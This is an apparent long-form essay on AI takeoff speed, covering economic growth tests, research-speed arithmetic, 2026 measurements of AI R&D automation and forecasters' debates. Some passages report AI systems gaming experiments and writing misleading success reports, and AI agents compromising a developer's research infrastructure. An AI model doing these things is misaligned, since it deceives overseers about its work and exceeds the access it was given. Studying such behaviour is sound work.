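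If we expect growth to speed up first in the leading countries, the United States is a better place to look. Richter (2026) reports in *Our Rate-Hike Economy* that the US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, about double its average over the past 20 years. At that pace, it would still take more than 16 years to double. One strong quarter is also poor evidence of a trend, and the fund's forecast for the whole year is 2.3%.

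AI explains only a small part of this growth. In *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate what would have happened without the boom in data centres. Spending on data centres and their equipment exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but Furman assumed that about three-quarters of the extra spending went on imports. The spending therefore raised US GDP by only about 0.3%. Including the effect of the accompanying rise in share prices, the boom raised GDP by about 0.6%, or roughly three months of ordinary growth.

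These figures measure the effect of spending on AI, not the effect of AI doing work. Furman sees signs that AI has begun to raise productivity, but calls them "debatable and not large" and leaves them out of the estimate.

Estimates of AI's contribution to US growth vary with how economists treat imports. The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington* (2026) reports shares for 2025 ranging from 92% to about zero. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) find that AI investment gave demand an outsized boost that year but contributed less to GDP growth. Capital Economics puts the contribution at about 0.3 percentage points in 2025 and expects a similar one in 2026, according to CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular* (2026). On all of these estimates, growth is far below the 18.9% a year needed for the economy to double in four years.

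AI companies' revenue has grown much faster, though not steadily. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue grew 50% between the second and third quarters of 2026. At that pace, it would multiply fivefold in a year. But OpenAI's annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier. According to *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (Hindustan Times, 2026), the company calculates this figure by combining revenue from active subscriptions with a yearly projection of recent usage, so it isn't a record of a year's sales.

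Revenue isn't output either, because GDP includes only the value that each business adds within the country. In an example from The Spokesman-Review, an American shop buys a Chinese sofa for $500 and sells it for $1,000, which adds about $500 to US GDP. If an AI company receives $1 million from a customer and spends $600,000 of it renting computers, the company itself adds $400,000.

How much AI sales add to total output also depends on the customer. If a business buys AI in place of other software of equal value, total output doesn't change. If it pays $1 million for AI and produces $5 million more as a result, total output rises by much more than the AI company's revenue.

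IBTimes UK's *Economists Warn of Permanent AI Layoffs and Weigh Donald Trump's Stimulus Options* cites economist Jared Bernstein's estimate that the AI industry's revenue is just under $300 billion. Even if all of that revenue counted as US output, it would be about 1% of the $31 trillion US GDP. But if it tripled every year, it would pass $31 trillion in a little over four years, so AI's small share of the economy today is weak evidence that a takeoff is far away.

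The economic test won't give a result until output starts to double within a year. If that happened in 2027, the takeoff would be fast, because output has grown only about 13% in the past four years. If growth rises in stages before then, the takeoff could still be slow. Both sides would expect today's ordinary growth at an early stage.

World output growth near 3% a year is some evidence against particular forecasts. Davidson's median results imply growth of about 8.6% a year when full automation is five years away, so either full automation is further away than that or AI's effects are lagging further behind its abilities than the model predicts. Data on world output alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

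The duration test requires the dates of human-level AI and superintelligence, both of which forecasters still place in the future. The first date may be hard to identify, since a developer could have human-level AI for months before outsiders learn of it. The point of no return is even harder to identify, because people could pass it without noticing.

Only the continuity test can give results while progress is still under way. METR's time horizons, for example, have stayed within about a year of their trend. But staying on trend so far can't rule out a later jump. In the costly surprise scenario, AI stays on trend until the month before the human-level system appears.

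## Why gradual progress can bring advanced AI sooner

In his 2018 essay, Christiano argued that a slower takeoff means AI has larger effects on the world, and sooner. Both sides of the dispute expect superintelligence to transform the world, but they disagree about the years before it exists. People who expect a fast takeoff think those years will look fairly ordinary because weaker systems will matter little compared with superintelligence, while people who expect a slow takeoff think weaker systems will already be changing the economy. If both sides expect superintelligence in 2040, those who expect a slower takeoff will expect AI to have changed the world more by 2035.

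If weaker AI systems help with research, stronger ones arrive sooner. A forum post makes this claim in its title, *For every choice of AGI difficulty, conditioning on gradual take-off implies shorter timelines*. Difficulty here means the total research progress needed to reach human-level AI, whether it comes from people or AI. The original title was "Gradual take-off implies shorter timelines", which a reader called very misleading because someone can consistently expect a sudden takeoff next week, or a gradual one after 2150. The longer title compares two possible futures that require the same amount of research to reach human-level AI.

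### Adding up the research

Take one year of research by people without AI's help as the unit of difficulty, and call the total D. Let s be the speed of research, so that s is 1 for unaided work and 2 when research goes twice as fast. Progress is speed summed over time, so human-level AI arrives after T years, where

∫₀ᵀ s dt = D.

On a graph of research speed against time, D is the area under the curve. A curve that stays low has to run for longer to cover the same area.

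It is more convenient to let speed depend on how far the research has got. Call this share u, running from 0 at the start to 1 at human-level AI. Each small step du takes D du / s(u) years, so

T = D ∫₀¹ du / s(u).

If AI helps at least as much in the gradual future as in the sudden one at every value of u, and helps more over some range of u, then T is smaller in the gradual future, whatever the shape of the curve.

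For example, let D be 20 years. In the sudden future, AI gives no help until the end, so s is 1 throughout and human-level AI takes 20 years. In the gradual future, the speed-up rises exponentially with progress and reaches a factor of 5 at the end, so s = 5^u. Then

T = 20(1 − 1/5) / ln 5 ≈ 9.9 years.

Research reaches twice its unaided speed after 20(1 − 1/2) / ln 5 ≈ 6.2 years, when 43% of the work is complete. The remaining 57% takes only 3.7 years.

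| Years from the start | Research speed in the gradual future | Research complete, gradual | Research complete, sudden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3 | 17% | 15% |
| 6 | 1.9 | 41% | 30% |
| 9 | 3.6 | 80% | 45% |
| 9.9 | 5 | 100% | 50% |

After three years, the two futures are only two percentage points apart, so early measurements of progress would do little to tell them apart.

The result depends heavily on when AI starts to help. If AI gave no help for the first nine-tenths of the research, and its speedup then rose to the same factor of 5 during the last tenth, human-level AI would take 19 years. Doubling the final factor to 10 in the gradual future would save only about two more years, so human-level AI would take 7.8 years.

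Some readers of the post thought the claim was almost trivial. One reworded it to say that, for any difficulty, faster growth before takeoff brings AI sooner, which nobody could dispute. Another suspected that the original seemed deep because it conflated this truism with a bolder claim that might be false. The equation is close to a truism, but the argument also depends on whether useful intermediate systems raise s, which is an empirical question.

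### How useful AI speeds up research

AI can speed up its own development most directly by doing some of the research. Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, add two longer feedback loops. AI that automates more tasks has more economic value, which attracts more investment in better AI. AI can also speed up the design of computer hardware, which makes computing cheaper.

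The investment loop is already visible. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at $13 billion in August 2025 and over $40 billion a year later. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, then more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. Worldwide corporate investment in AI more than doubled in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. If developers could sell nothing until AI matched people at nearly everything, they would have to raise all their money on the promise of later profits.

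Investment has quickly increased the supply of computing power. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) estimates that the world's supply of AI computing has grown a thousandfold since the beginning of 2022. Before ChatGPT's release that November, manufacturers were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mainly for video games, and chip factories could easily switch to new designs. Some of the growth therefore came from redirecting existing capacity, which developers can't do indefinitely.

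AI that takes over jobs could also free people to work on AI as researchers, engineers, overseers or producers of training data. This probably matters less than investment, because few displaced workers could quickly become AI researchers. Not all extra effort goes into making AI more capable, either. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) records a 77% rise in documented work on safety and alignment between January and September, partly because existing researchers moved into it.

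Stronger intermediate systems can also give developers reasons to slow down. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its latest models intended for release. In August, it restricted work on its Astra model further after finding early evidence of dangerous hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that computing power for Astra-class models in the affected work fell by another 59% in the following week. But researchers moved about 85% of that computing to other models, so the total hardly changed. The restrictions delayed one line of work much more than they reduced the resources for AI research as a whole.

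### Earlier dates in forecasting models

Davidson's model includes all three loops. Without help from AI, his central takeoff of about three years would last about 2.5 times as long, so full automation would arrive four or five years later. The total effect on the date is larger, because AI can also speed up research before his takeoff begins, which is when AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks.

The AI Futures Project found a similar effect when it lowered its estimate of how much early AI would speed up AI research. Its older model, from the time of *AI 2027*, predicted a superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding version of the automated coder, in January 2027. With median settings, its December 2025 model predicted one in December 2031. The group attributed about two years of the five-year delay to a smaller effect from AI R&D automation before the milestone. Slower expected growth in computing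 and staff added about a year, as did counting the computing power that experiments need. Other changes to the settings added the remaining year.

The older model used the same kind of curve as the worked example. An AI halfway to the milestone had half the final speed-up on a logarithmic scale, so a final factor of 5 would mean a factor of √5, or 2.2, at the halfway point. In the newer model, AIs partway to the milestone provide less of a speed-up. Changing the worked example's curve from 5^u to 5^(u²) shows how much this can matter. The final factor is still 5, but the halfway factor falls to 1.5, and human-level AI takes 13.0 years instead of 9.9.

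The two-year delay reflects both early help from AI and the group's correction to how the model handled diminishing returns. The older model assumed that if AI permanently doubled the speed of software research, software efficiency would permanently grow twice as fast, even though improvements become harder to find. About half of the reduction in early speed-ups came from fixing a separate bug.

A cleaner comparison removes AI's early help and changes nothing else. When a forum commenter did this with Lifland's version of the older model, the median date for the superhuman coder moved from around the beginning of 2029 to March 2031. Early help therefore made the milestone arrive about two years sooner in that model too, though the size of the help was still an assumption.

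### Measurements of AI R&D automation in 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much AI R&D is done by AI. The company rates its work on Epoch AI's six-level scale, which runs from no AI involvement to AI working without human involvement. At the second-highest level, AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D in this sense in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude either led or collaborated on over 90% of the work, but it was not fully autonomous in any area the company measured.

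Converting a share of the work into a speed-up requires assumptions. If the 26% is measured by the time people would have spent on the tasks, and Claude's tasks now take them no time, they would get through the whole workload 1 / (1 − 0.26) = 1.35 times as fast. In practice, supervision takes time, which lowers the figure, while AI's help with the remaining tasks raises it.

Anthropic judged in August that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

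Randomised trials give more direct evidence about individual tasks. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours of working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes an AI model. The researchers randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. But the trial covered only one task with a clear score, and it compared two AI models, so it doesn't show how fast people would have worked without AI.

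OpenAI's November figures cover a wider range of work. Between March and October, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded at 79% of assignments to monitor training runs, but only 25% of those to write code for running finished models. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026), OpenAI warned that some of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate.

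The time people save also depends on how long they spend checking the agent's work. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours and an agent succeeds 46% of the time. If checking takes half an hour and the researcher does the whole task whenever the agent fails, the researcher spends an average of 0.5 + 0.54 × 3 = 2.1 hours. If checking takes more than about 1.4 hours, delegating takes longer on average than doing the task without the agent.

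When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their AI agents for three months, the median answers were 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. If a team with agents and 60% of its staff is as productive as the full team without agents, each person with agents does the work of about 1.7 people without them. This estimate depends on the researchers' judgment of how productive each team would be, which could be wrong.

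Even a correct estimate of researchers' productivity would overstate the effect on AI progress, because experiments also need computing power. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that people would have to work about five times as fast to double the pace of AI progress, and puts the figure in the AI Futures Project's model at around eight. Anthropic thought the necessary gain was about ten times larger than the one it had observed, an estimate the Redwood post considers much too pessimistic.

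If progress rises as a fixed power of labour speed, Redwood's estimate and the AI Futures Project's figure imply that people working 1.8 times as fast would make AI progress only 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast. To make progress 5 times as fast, as at the end of the worked example, they would have to work about 40 to 125 times as fast. AI would have to take over far more of the research than it does now, or help developers get much more from each experiment.

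People still supply most of the important ideas at OpenAI. Infobae reports that researchers who worked on the initial training of GPT-6 Astra credited every central idea they named to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. Those working on later training and safety monitoring still credited all their ideas to people. At Anthropic, Claude has become better at choosing what to do next. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude matched human judgement at difficult points in real research sessions 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

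Measures of the resulting models show less change than measures of research activity. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year on the company's capability index since August 2025. Epoch AI's index has risen 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is about 17% higher, but the indexes use different tests, so the gap may not reflect faster progress.

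OpenAI also tracks how well its models predict text, and this measure began improving much faster in 2026. The company attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only partly to automation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*. AI progress had also accelerated earlier, around the time of the first reasoning models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts that acceleration at 90% and dates it to April 2024, nearly two years before Claude led even 1% of Anthropic's AI R&D.

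Epoch AI also tested whether AI could carry out a research project from start to finish. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave 3,000 hours of GPU time each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, and asked each model to invent a better way to train an AI after its initial training. They compared the results with a method humans had recently invented, in which an AI teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Neither model had seen this method.

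Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. After adjusting for the slowdown and excluding gains from rerunning near-identical experiments, Owen and Bye put the figure at 15%. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models repeated experiments until chance produced better scores, and their reports misleadingly suggested success. Newer models that had probably learned about the human method in training did better but still failed to match it, so they also struggled to carry out a known idea.

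AI also performed poorly on more ordinary work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November the organisation tried six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own staff's tasks, and none met its standard for employees.

These results are good evidence that AI could not yet replace researchers. But the fixed-difficulty argument only requires that AI bring the date nearer by helping people who still choose the ideas and check the results. The evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI makes it likely that AI already helps to some extent in this way. How much this speeds up progress is much less certain than the growth in AI's share of the work.

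### When extra resources add nothing

Even with difficulty fixed, a gradual takeoff won't bring AI sooner if developers in the sudden future already have all the resources they can use. One reader of the post correctly raised this objection. If more money, people and AI labour can't speed up research, s stays at 1 in both futures and each takes 20 years, so the gradual future is no slower than the sudden one.

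AI might also speed up only part of the research. Suppose experiments that nothing can speed up take half the time in every step, and AI speeds up the rest as in the worked example. The experiments then take 10 years and everything else takes 5. AI still brings the date five years nearer, but this is half the original saving. Even at the end, when AI makes its part of the work five times as fast, research as a whole goes only about 1.7 times as fast (1 / (0.5 + 0.5/5)).

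Computing power is the most plausible shortage. Epoch AI notes that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, so in the short run some extra spending will raise prices without producing more chips. OpenAI expects that computing power will limit progress more as other constraints ease, and that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time.

But the objection holds only if those limits would be just as tight in a future with a sudden takeoff. Today's demand for chips comes partly from AI products that people already pay for. If AI had no valuable uses before reaching human level, investors would have to spend about as much based on its promise alone. Even when chips are scarce, AI can still help in other ways, such as by choosing better experiments.

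Gradual growth in AI's economic value doesn't guarantee faster research either. AI might earn trillions of dollars from entertainment and customer service without helping AI researchers or attracting any resources they can use. The takeoff could then pass the economic test while s stayed at 1. Conversely, if developers keep their best AI for research, world output may rise little even as AI brings the next milestone much nearer. The argument therefore depends on gradual growth in AI's contribution to research, which may not show up in world output.

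### Fixing the date of the halfway point

Another objection holds the date of an intermediate system fixed across the two futures, instead of the total difficulty. Suppose that, before counting any help from earlier systems, halfway AI arrives in year 20 in both futures. Human-level AI arrives the same year in the sudden future and in year 30 in the gradual one. The reader who raised the objection supposed that help from earlier systems in the gradual future would bring halfway AI forward to year 10 and human-level AI forward to year 25. Human-level AI would still arrive five years later than in the sudden future.

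The arithmetic is correct, but the two futures are no longer equally difficult. The second half of the journey takes no time in the sudden future, so it can't require much research, whereas in the gradual future it still requires years of work. "Halfway" here refers to how capable the AI is, not how much of the necessary research people and AI have done.

The worked example shows how large the difference in difficulty must be to reverse the result. Start the clock when halfway AI arrives, with 10 years of unaided research left in the gradual future. AI's help then raises the speed of research from 2.2 to 5:

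| Future | Unaided research still needed | Speed of research | Time to human-level AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | 10 years | Rises from 2.2 to 5 | 3.1 years |
| Sudden, with the same research left | 10 years | 1 | 10 years |
| Sudden, with little research left | 1 year | 1 | 1 year |

Even with the halfway date fixed, the gradual future reaches advanced AI almost seven years sooner when both futures have the same research left. The sudden future comes first only if it needs less than 3.1 years of further unaided research. If AI also gave some steady help in that future, the limit would be higher. At 1.7 times the unaided speed, for example, it would be 5.2 years.

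This objection matters because forecasters can observe today's AI but not the total difficulty of human-level AI. Gradual and sudden progress would both start from today's systems. If progress will be sudden because those systems are one idea short of human-level AI, little research may remain and human-level AI could be near. If it will be sudden because AI will give little help until a long research programme is complete, human-level AI is further away than it would be with gradual progress. The fixed-difficulty argument applies only to the second case.

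## Whether expecting a slow takeoff means expecting a later one

If weaker AI systems speed up research, gradual progress brings human-level AI sooner than a sudden jump would, assuming it is equally hard to build in both cases. But forecasters don't know how hard it is to build, and someone who expects gradual progress may also think it is harder, and so expect it later than someone who expects a jump.

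Suppose a forecaster thinks human-level AI needs either 5 or 40 more years of unaided research. In a gradual future, AI's help grows as in the worked example above and roughly halves the wait. In a sudden future, AI gives no help until the end. The forecaster considers gradual and sudden futures equally likely, but thinks most gradual futures are hard and most sudden ones are easy:

| Unaided research needed | Wait in a gradual future | Wait in a sudden future |
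|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.5 years (5% chance) | 5 years (40% chance) |
| 40 years | 19.9 years (45% chance) | 40 years (10% chance) |
| Average | 18.1 years | 12 years |

Gradual futures arrive sooner than sudden ones in each of the first two rows, but six years later on average. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. The reversal here depends on how strongly difficulty is correlated with gradual progress. 90% of the gradual futures are hard, and they arrive later on average as long as fewer than about 38% of the sudden ones are hard.

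The forum post that made the fixed-difficulty claim acknowledges that someone who thinks every improvement in AI is hard to make will probably expect a takeoff that is both gradual and late. Someone who thinks explosive growth requires only modest abilities may instead expect a sudden takeoff soon, before businesses have had time to use AI much.

### Two graphs of slow and fast takeoff

Yudkowsky objected to Christiano's statement that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact sooner. He called the wording disingenuous because it measures "sooner" from the date when superintelligence becomes reachable, and that date depends on how one thinks AI's abilities grow. Writing in 2021, he thought people with slow-takeoff views usually expected large effects later, counting from that year.

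The two sides picture different graphs of AI's influence over time. On the forum post's graph, the gradual curve rises first and reaches the threshold for explosive growth earlier, while the sudden curve stays low for longer and then shoots up. On the graph Yudkowsky considered correct, the sudden curve shoots up early. The gradual curve starts to rise only a little before the sudden one peaks, then climbs gently to a later peak.

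For example, the sudden curve on Yudkowsky's graph might peak in 2030, while the slow one starts rising in 2029 and peaks in 2040. AI would then have more influence in the slow future than in the sudden one for about a year, and less for most of the following decade.

Both graphs can be right, because the one in the forum post compares futures of equal difficulty, while Yudkowsky's lets difficulty vary. He had a good point about the wording, since most readers would take "sooner" to mean sooner from now. But his graph doesn't show that slow-takeoff views usually go with later dates, which is a claim about what people believe and why. Christiano's practical point also holds on either graph, since AI has already changed the world a great deal by the time the slow curve reaches superintelligence.

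### If AGI arrived tomorrow

Stefan Schubert, a reader of the forum post, offered a counterexample. Suppose a sudden takeoff produces AGI tomorrow. A gradual takeoff couldn't produce it that soon, so at that level of difficulty, gradual progress doesn't seem to make AGI arrive sooner.

Another reader replied that the example compares two different difficulties. If AGI can arrive tomorrow, people already know enough to build it. If the takeoff has to be gradual, they don't know enough, which is partly why it will be gradual.

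The reply is right about the arithmetic, but Schubert's example still exposes a gap in the claim. If one day of research remains, a gradual future at the same difficulty also has at most a day to go. The four-year doubling that the economic test requires cannot happen in a day, so a gradual takeoff is impossible at that difficulty and there is nothing to compare with the sudden one. A third reader concluded that the example refutes the claim only if an impossible takeoff counts as a late one.

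The example helps explain why sudden takeoffs might come sooner on average. Anyone who gives some probability to AGI within the next few months has to assign all of it to sudden takeoffs. Those early dates lower the average date for sudden takeoffs but not for gradual ones.

### Causes that affect both date and duration

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model varies difficulty along with its other inputs, so its simulations can show whether nearer dates go with shorter takeoffs. The project reports that in 17% of all simulations, doublings of AI's boost to research sped up at least as sharply as in *AI 2027*. Among simulations that produced a superhuman coder in 2027, the figure was 35%. A takeoff that sharp was therefore about twice as likely in this group as in the full set, although most simulations in the group still had a more gradual one.

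Part of the link comes from settings that matter both before and after the superhuman coder. For instance, if new ideas become harder to find only slowly, software improves quickly both on the way to that milestone and afterwards. The group also built in a link by assuming that AI's research taste tends to improve fast when its coding does. That seems reasonable, but it means the 35% partly reflects the group's judgement, so it isn't independent evidence for the correlation.

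The link may have become stronger or weaker since then. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) introduced new ways to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder needs. They had come to distrust METR's time horizons for this purpose because nobody knows what horizon corresponds to fully automated coding. Their preferred method extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers' work.

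One new measurement can still change the forecast for several stages at once. In November, Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulations in which AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast by that month, to match METR's findings at Anthropic. In these simulations, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the dates moved later, because this implied that the speed-up had been growing more slowly.

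Many people who doubt that an intelligence explosion is near also point to a cause that would make takeoff both later and slower. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises their arguments. Naam expects diminishing returns, with each gain in AI's abilities speeding up research by less. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last, and estimate that ideas in AI research are probably becoming harder to find. If they are right, AI will take longer to automate research and will also improve more slowly once it has.

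Ege Erdil, a researcher who took part in an Epoch AI podcast, expects a late change for a related reason. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, he thought common sense, physical tasks and acting independently would be especially hard for AI, and his median date for US growth above 5% a year was around 2055 to 2060. At 5% a year, output takes about 14 years to double, so even growth at that rate would be far slower than a four-year doubling.

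Kokotajlo doubted that a later takeoff would also be a longer one. Part of him thought a late takeoff should be extremely fast, because developers would have accumulated vast amounts of computing power by then. He also expected that the first methods to cross the important thresholds would use that power very inefficiently, which would leave a lot of room for improvement. Suppose a developer's computers can run only 1,000 copies of the first human-level AI. If researchers then find a way to run each copy with a thousandth of the computing power, the developer can run a million copies on the same computers.

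This effect would be largest if a missing idea had held AI back while computing power accumulated. If a lack of computing power had held AI back instead, developers would cross the threshold about as soon as they had enough, and would have little to spare.

The growth rate of computing power has the opposite effect, since a later takeoff would be slower if computing power were growing more slowly by then. In the exchange under *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, Christiano noted that investment in AI could grow even faster before AI transforms the economy, especially if the date is near. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* assumes that computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and twofold in 2030, then slows steadily to 1.25-fold growth in 2058. Halfway through that decline, in 2044, it would grow about 1.6-fold. If a takeoff needs 100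 times more computing power, that would take just under five years at 2.6-fold a year and more than nine at the 2044 rate.

A late takeoff would start with more computing power but add to it more slowly. Which effect is larger depends on how much more computing power AI needs after it first matches people.

Cotra thinks someone who expects a slower takeoff will probably also expect AI to automate science later, which leaves room for progress to speed up more beforehand. In Planned Obsolescence, a blog on the future of AI, she shows AI automating science in 2028 on both the fast and slow views, but she explains in a footnote that she fixed the date only to make them easier to compare. If she is right, Yudkowsky is correct that the slow view puts the milestone later, and Christiano is correct that the world will have changed more by the time it arrives.

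Surveys could easily show the reverse if, as Cotra argues, people who expect AGI very soon often mean a milder version of it. To find out whether a takeoff's date and duration are really linked, researchers would have to ask all respondents about the same two milestones.

Some evidence also points to both a nearer date and a slower takeoff. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project estimated that the leading AI companies' revenue was about $20 billion and growing 4.1-fold a year. If that pace continued, it would reach $100 trillion, close to today's world output, around the end of 2031. The group gave this extrapolation some weight but noted that every earlier fast-growing technology industry had eventually levelled off.

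High revenue before takeoff is also expected on the slow view. One forum argument assumes that on the fast view, AI's annual revenue just before explosive growth could be anywhere from $10 million to $10 trillion, with each factor of ten equally likely. On the slow view, it reaches tens of trillions. If revenue passes $100 billion without explosive growth, four of the fast view's six factors of ten are ruled out, and someone who started at even odds should give the slow view a 75% chance. The industry has already passed $100 billion, according to the earlier estimate of just under $300 billion.

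A critic replied that the fast view doesn't imply any particular level of revenue for weaker AI systems. The critic argued that it was obvious long ago that AI could earn billions, since the translation industry alone was worth about $60 billion a year. This is a fair objection to the 75%. But if AI revenue keeps rising into the trillions, it will be much harder to maintain that AI has little effect before takeoff.

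### Why near dates make the economic test hard to pass

The growth rate of revenue is a problem for the slow view, even if the size of revenue favors it. In the two-part economy described earlier, the four-year clause fails if AI output grows more than about 3.2-fold a year. If AI output grew as fast as revenue, at 4.1-fold a year, AI would come to dominate the economy too quickly for total output to double over four years first.

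To illustrate the tension, Kokotajlo argued that if human-level AI arrives in 2030, Christiano's view implies that world output should be doubling in 2029 and should already have doubled between 2025 and 2028. Growth should therefore have been speeding up when Kokotajlo wrote, but he saw no sign that it was.

He added that a near date would mean investors were overlooking an enormous opportunity. If existing ideas could produce extremely powerful AI with less than ten million times more computing power, developers could have made huge profits by spending more. Christiano's argument for gradual progress relies on investors noticing such opportunities early.

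People can resolve the tension between a slow takeoff and an early date by doubting either one. Kokotajlo thought Cotra and Christiano mostly became more doubtful about dates within ten years, while he mostly became more doubtful about a slow takeoff. They therefore moved towards "slow and later" and he moved towards "fast and soon", although they were all responding to the same facts. This could produce a correlation among forecasters between expecting a slow takeoff and expecting a later one, even if nothing about the technology connected speed and timing.

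The remaining time can be put into figures. Suppose world output has grown 3% a year up to December 2026. Any of those ordinary years that fall within the four-year interval contribute little growth, so the remaining years have to make up for them:

| First one-year doubling begins | Ordinary years already in the four-year interval | Growth needed in each remaining year |
|---|---|---|
| December 2027 | 3 | 83% |
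| December 2028 | 2 | 37% |
| December 2029 | 1 | 25% |
| December 2030 | 0 | 19% |

The eight-year clause leaves even less time, because output has to complete an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling begins. If output doubles within one year and didn't shrink the year before, it also doubles over the two years ending at the same moment. The first two-year doubling therefore begins at least a year before the first one-year doubling.

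Kokotajlo later put the argument more directly. He expects world output to double in a year or less once superintelligence exists, so the takeoff can be slow only if businesses use weaker AI widely enough, and for long enough, to double the economy first. If superintelligence is a few years away, there isn't enough time for that.

This argument assumes that superintelligence would spread through the economy almost at once, and that weaker AI can't spread fast enough to double output in the time left. If governments restricted superintelligence, or it needed years to build factories and power stations, output could take four years to double after superintelligence arrived, and only later double in a single year. In the gradual release scenario described earlier, superintelligence arrives in 2030 and the takeoff still meets both clauses.

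The assumption about weaker AI looks safer. Faster, Please!'s *How to give a commencement speech about AI without getting booed* describes a Forecasting Research Institute survey of more than 500 people, including economists and AI professionals. Both groups gave about a 47% chance to "moderate progress", in which AI automates substantial work but falls well short of matching people at all cognitive work. Economists expected near-term growth of about 2.5% in that scenario. This supports Kokotajlo's view that weaker AI won't double the economy within a few years, but it doesn't show how fast the economy would grow with superintelligence.

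Christiano's forecast dates have changed a lot. In the exchange about whether slow takeoffs might look fast, he thought AI would most likely transform the economy in the 2030s. He suspected that people who found a slow takeoff hard to imagine had trouble picturing this happening in the 2030s instead of the 2020s. A date in the 2030s left five to ten years for AI revenue to grow into the trillions.

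In November 2026, Christiano (2026) said in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, by Zvi (2026), quotes him as giving about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow down. Christiano also said AI had moved "way faster than I anticipated". Dates this near are unusual even among people who fear AI takeover, most of whom still expect the most extreme risks to be a few years away, not a few months, Mother Jones reports.

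If superintelligence arrives within a year and doubles world output in the following year, the takeoff will almost certainly fail Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, but his broader picture of how AI develops may still be right. AI could go through many useful intermediate stages, but too quickly for the economy to double along the way. Zvi remarks that, apart from the timing, the world Christiano now describes is very close to the one he might have described in 2016.

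### Gradual automation by 2032

METR's model, which Thomas Kwa published in February 2026, shows how AI R&D automation could be both gradual and near. Kwa simplified the AI Futures Project's model from 33 parameters to eight and made three deliberately cautious assumptions: time horizons don't grow faster than exponentially, AI never automates quite all of AI R&D, and extra work on one research task can't make up for a shortage on another.

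Let f be the share of AI R&D tasks that AI can automate. In Kwa's model,

f / (1 − f) = (CS / E)^v

where C is computing power and S is the efficiency of the algorithms, so CS is effective compute. E is the effective compute at which AI can automate half the tasks, and v determines how quickly further gains turn into automation. In Kwa's range for v, going from 50% to 73% takes between 4.5 and 67 times more effective compute. Going from 50% to 99% takes between about a thousand and 240 million times more.

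Even increases that large might not take long, because effective compute was growing very fast. METR estimates that in January 2026 algorithms were becoming five times as efficient each year. With computing power growing 2.6-fold a year, effective compute was growing 13-fold. Kwa assumed that AI could already automate 25–50% of the tasks. Starting from the middle of that range, with a middle value for 1/v, 13-fold annual growth would bring automation to 99% in 5.7 years, or around September 2031.

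The full model gives a median of late 2032, although another passage of the same note says the middle of that year. It arrives later than the simple calculation because computing power grows more slowly after 2029 and software becomes harder to improve. Automation offsets only part of this. Research output in the model is proportional to

(L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ

where L is the number of human researchers, and α and ζ are the returns to labour and computing power. When AI does 99% of the tasks, people can put 100 times as much effort into each task that remains. But α is only about 0.1 to 0.35 in Kwa's range, so this makes research just 1.6 to 5 times as productive. Growth in computing power adds much more, and research output in most simulations is 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035.

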